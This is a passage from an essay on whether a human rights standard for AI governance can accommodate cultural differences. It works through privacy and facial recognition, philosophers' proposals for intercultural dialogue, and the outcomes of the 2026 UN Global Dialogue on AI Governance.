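Collective ideas of privacy are the hardest to fit into a human rights standard. *Lost in Translation* (2026) studied how people in different cultures interpret the usual values of AI ethics. Participants said that they often decide about privacy together, with the well-being and reputation of the family or community in mind. One mentioned the extended family in Māori culture. Relatives do have a stake in facial recognition, since a match that links a daughter to a protest may bring the police to her parents' door. This is a reason to let the parents object too, but not to let them consent on her behalf, because she would then have no protection from her own family or from an official who claimed to speak for it.

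Cultures may also agree on what privacy covers but disagree about how much it matters. The Carnegie Council borrows a distinction from the political theorist Michael Walzer between "thin" rights, such as freedom from slavery and genocide, which no government openly rejects, and "thick" rights, which lack universal agreement. It notes that differences over thick rights are often about priority, not content. Privacy from cameras is probably a thick right. A country that worries more about crime might therefore let the police search live video for any murder suspect, while another might allow this only when a terrorist attack is imminent. But if either country identified everyone in every street all the time, it could not claim that it had merely ranked safety above privacy, because privacy would never take priority over anything.

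Donnelly's levels can't settle every case, because people may disagree about which level a rule belongs to. A government might describe consent by the head of a household as its own conception of privacy, while critics describe it as a denial of the concept. Griffin's account of agency helps here, because a woman whose brother can authorise the police to track her is less able to live as she chooses, which is what the right was supposed to protect. Someone who rejects normative agency will still need another ground, and this is the best support for Wong's claim that the philosophical question matters.

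### Have advocates neglected culture?

Smuha's defence of human rights was circulating by April 2020, some months before Wong's commentary. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Beyond a Human Rights Based Approach To AI Governance* (2020), a summary of Smuha's paper, relativism might suit consumers choosing between products, but it makes it hard for regulators to write common rules. Smuha still saw some value in attending to local context. Smuha answered the criticism that rights are too individualistic by arguing that free, healthy and educated people also make for a better society.

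Smuha's answer to the complaint that human rights are too abstract comes closest to what Wong wants. Abstract rights can apply to new situations, but someone has to interpret them. European human rights law gives national authorities some latitude to do this, known as the "margin of appreciation". Critics say this latitude weakens rights. Smuha defended it, arguing that authorities closer to a case can see details that others would miss. This lets local culture influence how a right is conceived and implemented, but it doesn't determine how wide the margin should be, and sometimes the national authorities' own conduct is in question.

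The charge of neglect is still fair against advocates who simply cited the Universal Declaration. It is weaker now that others, such as Kriebitz and colleagues, have written at length about cultural rights, but advocates still need to explain how a human rights standard can take account of culture, even though some have begun to do so.

### Balancing, cultural rights and co-optation

A human rights lawyer might reply that the law has always taken account of culture, because local conditions can affect whether a restriction on a right is necessary and proportionate. Face recognition may be proportionate at a station that has received bomb threats but not at a quiet village market.

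This reply is right about facts such as bomb threats, but less convincing about values. To decide whether a restriction is proportionate, a judge must weigh privacy against order. The proportionality test does not specify how much weight each should get, and judges from different cultures may weigh them differently. Culture therefore has a place in legal reasoning, but its influence often goes unstated, so Wong's demand for an explanation applies to judges as well as philosophers.

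Human rights law also protects culture directly, through rights to take part in cultural life and, for members of minorities, to practise their own culture and use their own language. In a submission to the United Nations, APC (2025), an association that campaigns on internet rights, called cultural rights inseparable from civil, political, economic and social rights. It said that AI systems both promote culture and control access to it, and that they affect the stories people tell and the languages they preserve. If police film a minority's religious gatherings, its members could invoke their cultural rights together with their right to privacy.

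Cultural rights belong to people and communities, and a government can't use them to justify violating other rights. UNESCO's member states stated in their 2001 declaration on cultural diversity that nobody may invoke diversity to infringe human rights or limit their scope. An official who defends surveillance in the name of culture therefore can't appeal to cultural rights, and the surveillance may violate them.

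Bad-faith actors can appeal to human rights as well as to culture. Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, thinks human rights law can define disputed words such as "fairness", make companies and governments legally accountable, and help stop firms from exploiting differences between national rules. But Su also warns that human rights law can be co-opted. Those who monitor human rights already tend to mistake good scores on required indicators for compliance, which cuts short debate about the underlying issues. Rights that are easy to measure get more attention than others. Companies that use such indicators to report on themselves become their own regulators, which weakens the law meant to restrain them.

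Adding culture to the standard could make this worse. A company selling face recognition to a police force might publish its error rates for each ethnic group, record how quickly it deletes images and certify that it has consulted community leaders. All of that could be accurate, and some of it useful, even if nobody had asked whether the police should identify people at protests. The consultation would be especially easy to abuse because the company could choose the leaders. Su concludes that human rights law has a place in governing AI but that people should not expect too much of it.

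## How cultures can agree on rules for AI through dialogue

A consultation can't settle anything between cultures if the company picks the participants. Many philosophers who want a better method call for intercultural dialogue, in which people from different cultures work out common rules together. Such dialogue is an obvious way to give cultural values the place Wong thinks they need in the human rights approach.

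### What Wong asks of a dialogue

Wong does not propose a procedure for dialogue between cultures in the abstract of *Cultural Differences as Excuses*. In the abstract of his 2025 chapter, *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights*, he promises responses to the problem of local values but again names no method. He does not say who should take part in a dialogue, what they must accept beforehand or who decides if they cannot agree.

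Wong's criticisms of other people's procedures are more specific. In 2009 he objected to the hope that cultures could share norms while justifying them differently, because such norms risked becoming too "thin", with no moral content left. Ten years later he and Charles Ess, of the University of Oslo, gave the opening presentation at the Oxford symposium behind the special issue, and they exchanged objections and replies. According to Ess (2020), in *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, Wong objected that people could use Ess's own procedure to justify clear evils, that it tolerated too much, and that it could not settle conflicts. Wong wanted strong commitments to particular values, so that people could take a stand against evils such as racism, genocide and violence against women. To meet his objections, a dialogue would have to produce rules with some moral content and allow participants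 to reject a practice outright.

### Ess's single norm with several interpretations

Ess developed his procedure out of conferences on culture and communication technology that he and Fay Sudweeks started in 1998. At the first one, researchers described a conflict in Australia. Western designers took openness and equal access to information for granted, whereas the Ngaluma, Injibandi and Banjima peoples have rules about who may hold which knowledge and do not speak the names of the dead. Ess calls the spread of values hidden in a design "computer-mediated colonization". He wanted cultures to find shared norms without one culture imposing its own.

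He found it in Aristotle, who observed that people use "healthy" in different but connected senses. An apple is healthy because it produces health, and an appetite is healthy because it is a sign of health. Both senses point towards one thing, in Greek *pros hen*. Ess thinks that practices in different cultures can point towards one norm in the same way. He does not number the steps, but his account implies four:

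1. Find a norm to which the practices of both cultures refer.
2. Describe how people in each culture interpret it, in the terms of their own traditions.
3. Judge whether each practice is a reasonable application of the norm.
4. Keep that judgment open to criticism and correct it when it proves mistaken.

Most of the difficulty lies in the third step, which depends on *phronēsis*, or practical wisdom. People acquire this capacity for judging particular cases through practice, and those who have it may still disagree.

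One of Ess's examples comes from the Association of Internet Researchers, which began writing ethical guidelines in 2000. Its committee of twenty included members from Japan, Malaysia and Thailand, and had to decide when a researcher may record people's behaviour in public. Dag Elgesem, a Norwegian member, explained that Norway restricts such recording considerably more than the United States does. But the two countries justified their rules in similar ways, giving most weight to what the people being recorded expected. Researchers could therefore follow different rules and still respect the same norm.

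This example is easy because both countries are Western and the researchers already wanted to avoid doing harm. Privacy is a harder case because many Buddhists regard the individual self as an illusion that causes suffering, so individual privacy can seem worthless or even shameful to them. Ess replies that people in China and Thailand do protect privacy, but mainly that of the family or group, whereas Germans and Americans mainly protect the individual's. In Donnelly's terms, these countries share the concept of privacy but have different conceptions of it.

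Ess contrasts his view with overlapping consensus, the philosopher John Rawls's term for agreement on the same norms by people who accept them for different reasons. Ess associates it with groups that live side by side in grudging tolerance. This is unfair to Rawls, who distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce. The more useful contrast is that an overlapping consensus allows for different reasons for accepting a norm, while Ess's view also allows the norm's meaning to vary.

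The freedom to interpret a shared norm differently could allow excuses. An interior ministry might say that its people understand privacy collectively, and that scanning every face in the street protects the community from intruders. It has named a shared norm and interpreted it locally, so it will pass the third step if it also judges its own case.

Ess accepts that people could misuse his procedure but replies that they can misuse any ethical doctrine. Just war theory, for example, allows some unintended civilian deaths in an attack on a military target, and governments have cynically stretched this into a general excuse for "collateral damage". He adds that practical wisdom includes the ability to recognise mistakes. That is true of people who want to find their mistakes, as the internet researchers did, but the ministry doesn't want to find a mistake it gains from.

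Ess concedes more in his reply to the objection about conflicts. He agrees that his pluralism cannot resolve every conflict and that people must sometimes take a stand. He takes his on human freedom, from which he derives rights to privacy and free expression, and a right to contest and disobey regimes that violate them. A citizen who objected to the ministry's cameras would have to rely on those rights, because pluralism alone would not help her. Ess therefore needs something close to the human rights approach for the cases that worry Wong most.

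### Practical agreement without shared principles

In the same special issue, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, a group of British and Chinese researchers, have a more limited aim. They recommend that people first correct their mistaken beliefs about one another, then work out which uses of AI need common rules and which can have rules that vary from place to place. Where common rules are needed, they suggest agreeing on concrete ones and letting each side keep its own reasons for accepting them.

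The group's best example of a mistaken belief comes from a translation. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan for China to become "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English translators rendered this as "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, took that wording to mean that China intended to dominate the industry. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also discuss China's social credit system, which is a collection of separate schemes, though many people in the West believe that it gives each of 1.4 billion citizens a single score.

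They conclude that people often underestimate how much misunderstanding, relative to fundamental disagreement, undermines trust between cultures. They do not claim that misunderstanding matters more than real conflict, and they accept that deep disagreements remain about the individual, society and the state. Their examples, together with survey evidence that Americans and Chinese hold false beliefs about each other, support this conclusion but do not show how much of the mistrust would disappear if everyone were better informed.

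For the final step they borrow an idea from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who noticed that people who disagree about fundamentals can often agree on a particular case. They mention the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which countries could not have concluded if they had first needed a common philosophy. But no state with nuclear weapons had joined the treaty, which makes it a discouraging precedent in that respect. The philosopher Charles Taylor gives a better example, that Buddhists and Western philosophers disagree greatly about humanity's place in the cosmos but can both find grounds for the same human rights.

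ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues answer Wong's 2009 objection by arguing that a norm is more robust if several traditions support it for substantial reasons of their own. This addresses the worry that an agreement might collapse, but a vague norm can have many sincere supporters and still require nothing of them. Their emphasis on concrete rules is a better answer. A rule that the police must delete pictures of bystanders within a day requires something specific, whatever anyone's reasons for accepting it. The parties will still lack a shared reason to guide them when a new technology appears that the rule does not cover.

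Someone acting in bad faith could exploit this procedure at each stage. When the parties are correcting mistaken beliefs, a government could dismiss accurate criticism as a Western misunderstanding. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues themselves list the use of AI to track Uighurs, a Muslim minority in China, among the causes of mistrust, and better translation would not remove that cause. When the parties sort issues, the government could classify surveillance as a matter on which countries may differ. And if parties don't have to give reasons, others can't apply the tests that expose a false appeal to culture. One amendment would let parties keep quiet about why they accept a rule but require reasons from any party that wants an exemption.

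### Rivalry between states and a bargain based on interest

Coeckelbergh agrees with Wong that the human rights approach takes too little account of culture, and also says that cultural differences should not be an excuse. He is attracted to a very open dialogue, in which participants do not fix the common ground in advance and human rights might be one part of a broader framework. He takes this idea partly from Rafael Capurro, who follows the interreligious thinker Raimon Panikkar in holding that no culture is complete in itself.

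But Coeckelbergh doubts that governments will take part in such a dialogue in the present political climate. The dialogue requires participants to make themselves vulnerable, while nationalists insist on security and borders. War destroys the trust that dialogue depends on. The United States and the European Union talk about human rights while competing with China, and China stresses social stability and rejects Western approaches. This rivalry gives governments a second excuse besides culture, because they can dismiss critics as agents of a competitor.

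As a fallback, Coeckelbergh suggests an argument in the style of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought that people need government to escape general conflict. If every state develops AI as it pleases, all may end up worse off, so they have a selfish reason to accept a few common rules. Coeckelbergh cites Henrik Sætra, who extends Hobbes's argument to world government. He thinks a realistic strategy might combine moral arguments with appeals to self-interest.

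Such a bargain makes sense where one state's conduct endangers another. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues give the example of military systems that react too fast for human judgment and could escalate a conflict that nobody wanted. It makes much less sense for domestic surveillance, because a government that stops scanning faces at protests gives up something it wants and gains little if a foreign government does the same. An agreement based purely on self-interest would therefore probably not protect citizens' privacy from their own state, which is where the appeal to culture does the most damage.

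ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues are more hopeful about persuading powerful states. They point out that international networks of experts helped to control nuclear arms during the Cold War and to protect the ozone layer. These precedents are encouraging, but both involved dangers that crossed borders.

### Cultural Co-Genesis

The two procedures from the special issue largely rest on the assumption that cultures' values are already formed when the dialogue begins. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, rejects this assumption. Younas, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lists Wong's commentary and the paper by ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues among works many of which treat culture as "a perspective to be managed". "Co-genesis" means that ethical values form when cultures meet. For Younas, people from different cultures should construct a principle of fairness together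 from the outset, perhaps from theories of distributive justice, Confucian harmony and Indigenous reciprocity, rather than write it in one culture and then translate it for the others.

This complaint has some merit. Anyone who starts from the Universal Declaration and then asks how much room to leave for culture has already decided that cultures must adapt to the Declaration. But the complaint is less fair to Wong, who calls cultural values essential to the human rights approach. Younas also cites Wong's commentary when describing relativists who see traditions as closed and possibly incommensurable, although Wong warns there against deferring to local culture.

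Younas argues that co-genesis is already happening, citing a database of more than 100 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and other bodies around the world. Fairness, transparency, privacy and dignity recur in them. But a company can adopt the word "privacy" without learning anything from another culture, and Younas notes that many of the documents cite or echo one another, so some of the agreement may come from copying.

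Younas offers a general orientation rather than a single method, so a regulator would get little help in telling whether a value emerged from dialogue or is a pretext that dialogue failed to expose. And if values emerge only from the encounter between cultures, someone the police misidentify today has no standard to appeal to until that encounter produces one. Co-genesis is more convincing as advice on how to write new principles for AI than as an account of what people are owed until those principles exist.

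### The first UN Global Dialogue

Younas wants people from different traditions to meet on equal terms, which is difficult when some cannot afford the journey. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues suggested translating important documents. They also suggested rotating conferences between continents, partly because visa rules keep some researchers away. Coeckelbergh would give poorer countries resources to take part, including training in ethics and technology.

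The United Nations tried something like this when it held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, as United Nations (2026) had announced. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Aneja and Gupta (2026) point out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the most important absentee was the United States.

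Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But five coalitions of campaigners complained in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that other participants had few chances to engage directly with governments. They asked the organisers to help people from the Global South obtain visas. According to a Chinese-language Xinhua report, Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that countries in the Global South generally lack the capacity to assess AI technology, audit its safety and set standards. A delegate from such a country may therefore have the right to speak but be unable to check a company's claims about its product.

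Governments differed in how much they said about human rights. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, named human rights as one of four priorities, along with safety, capacity and transparency. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI "grounded in international human rights law". According to EJIL: Talk!, the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights in theirs either. The three scholars conclude that jurisdictions disagree on whether a global human rights approach is needed.

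This does not show a division between cultures. Uruguay delivered the statement of the Group of 77 (2026), but invoked human rights law when it spoke for itself. Japan had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights the year before. The Group of 77's silence may reflect its priorities or the need for wording that all its members could accept. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, told the meeting in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that AI was "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South. That claim concerns money and technology, and is not a request for exemption from a right.

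The meeting produced no binding agreement. The co-chairs wrote a summary, but Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that it has less political weight because governments did not negotiate its text. According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence": the promise of AI for development, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights, especially those of children, and the need for international cooperation. The co-chairs mention culture and language among the matters AI affects, but they do not discuss in any of the four points what to do when a government says that local values conflict with a right.

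This result fits the expectations of ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues fairly well, since countries with very different politics could all support wider access to AI. The co-chairs completed only the first step in Ess's procedure. They named human rights as a shared norm, but their four points do not compare how governments interpret it or judge whether any particular practice respects it. Aneja and Gupta observe that domestic surveillance was largely missing from the discussions, so governments had little occasion to defend it on cultural or other grounds.

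The five coalitions wanted the co-chairs to name uses of AI that governments should ban or suspend, including biometric mass surveillance and social scoring that leads to harmful treatment. A government that wanted to keep such a system would then have to explain its reasons to the others. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.
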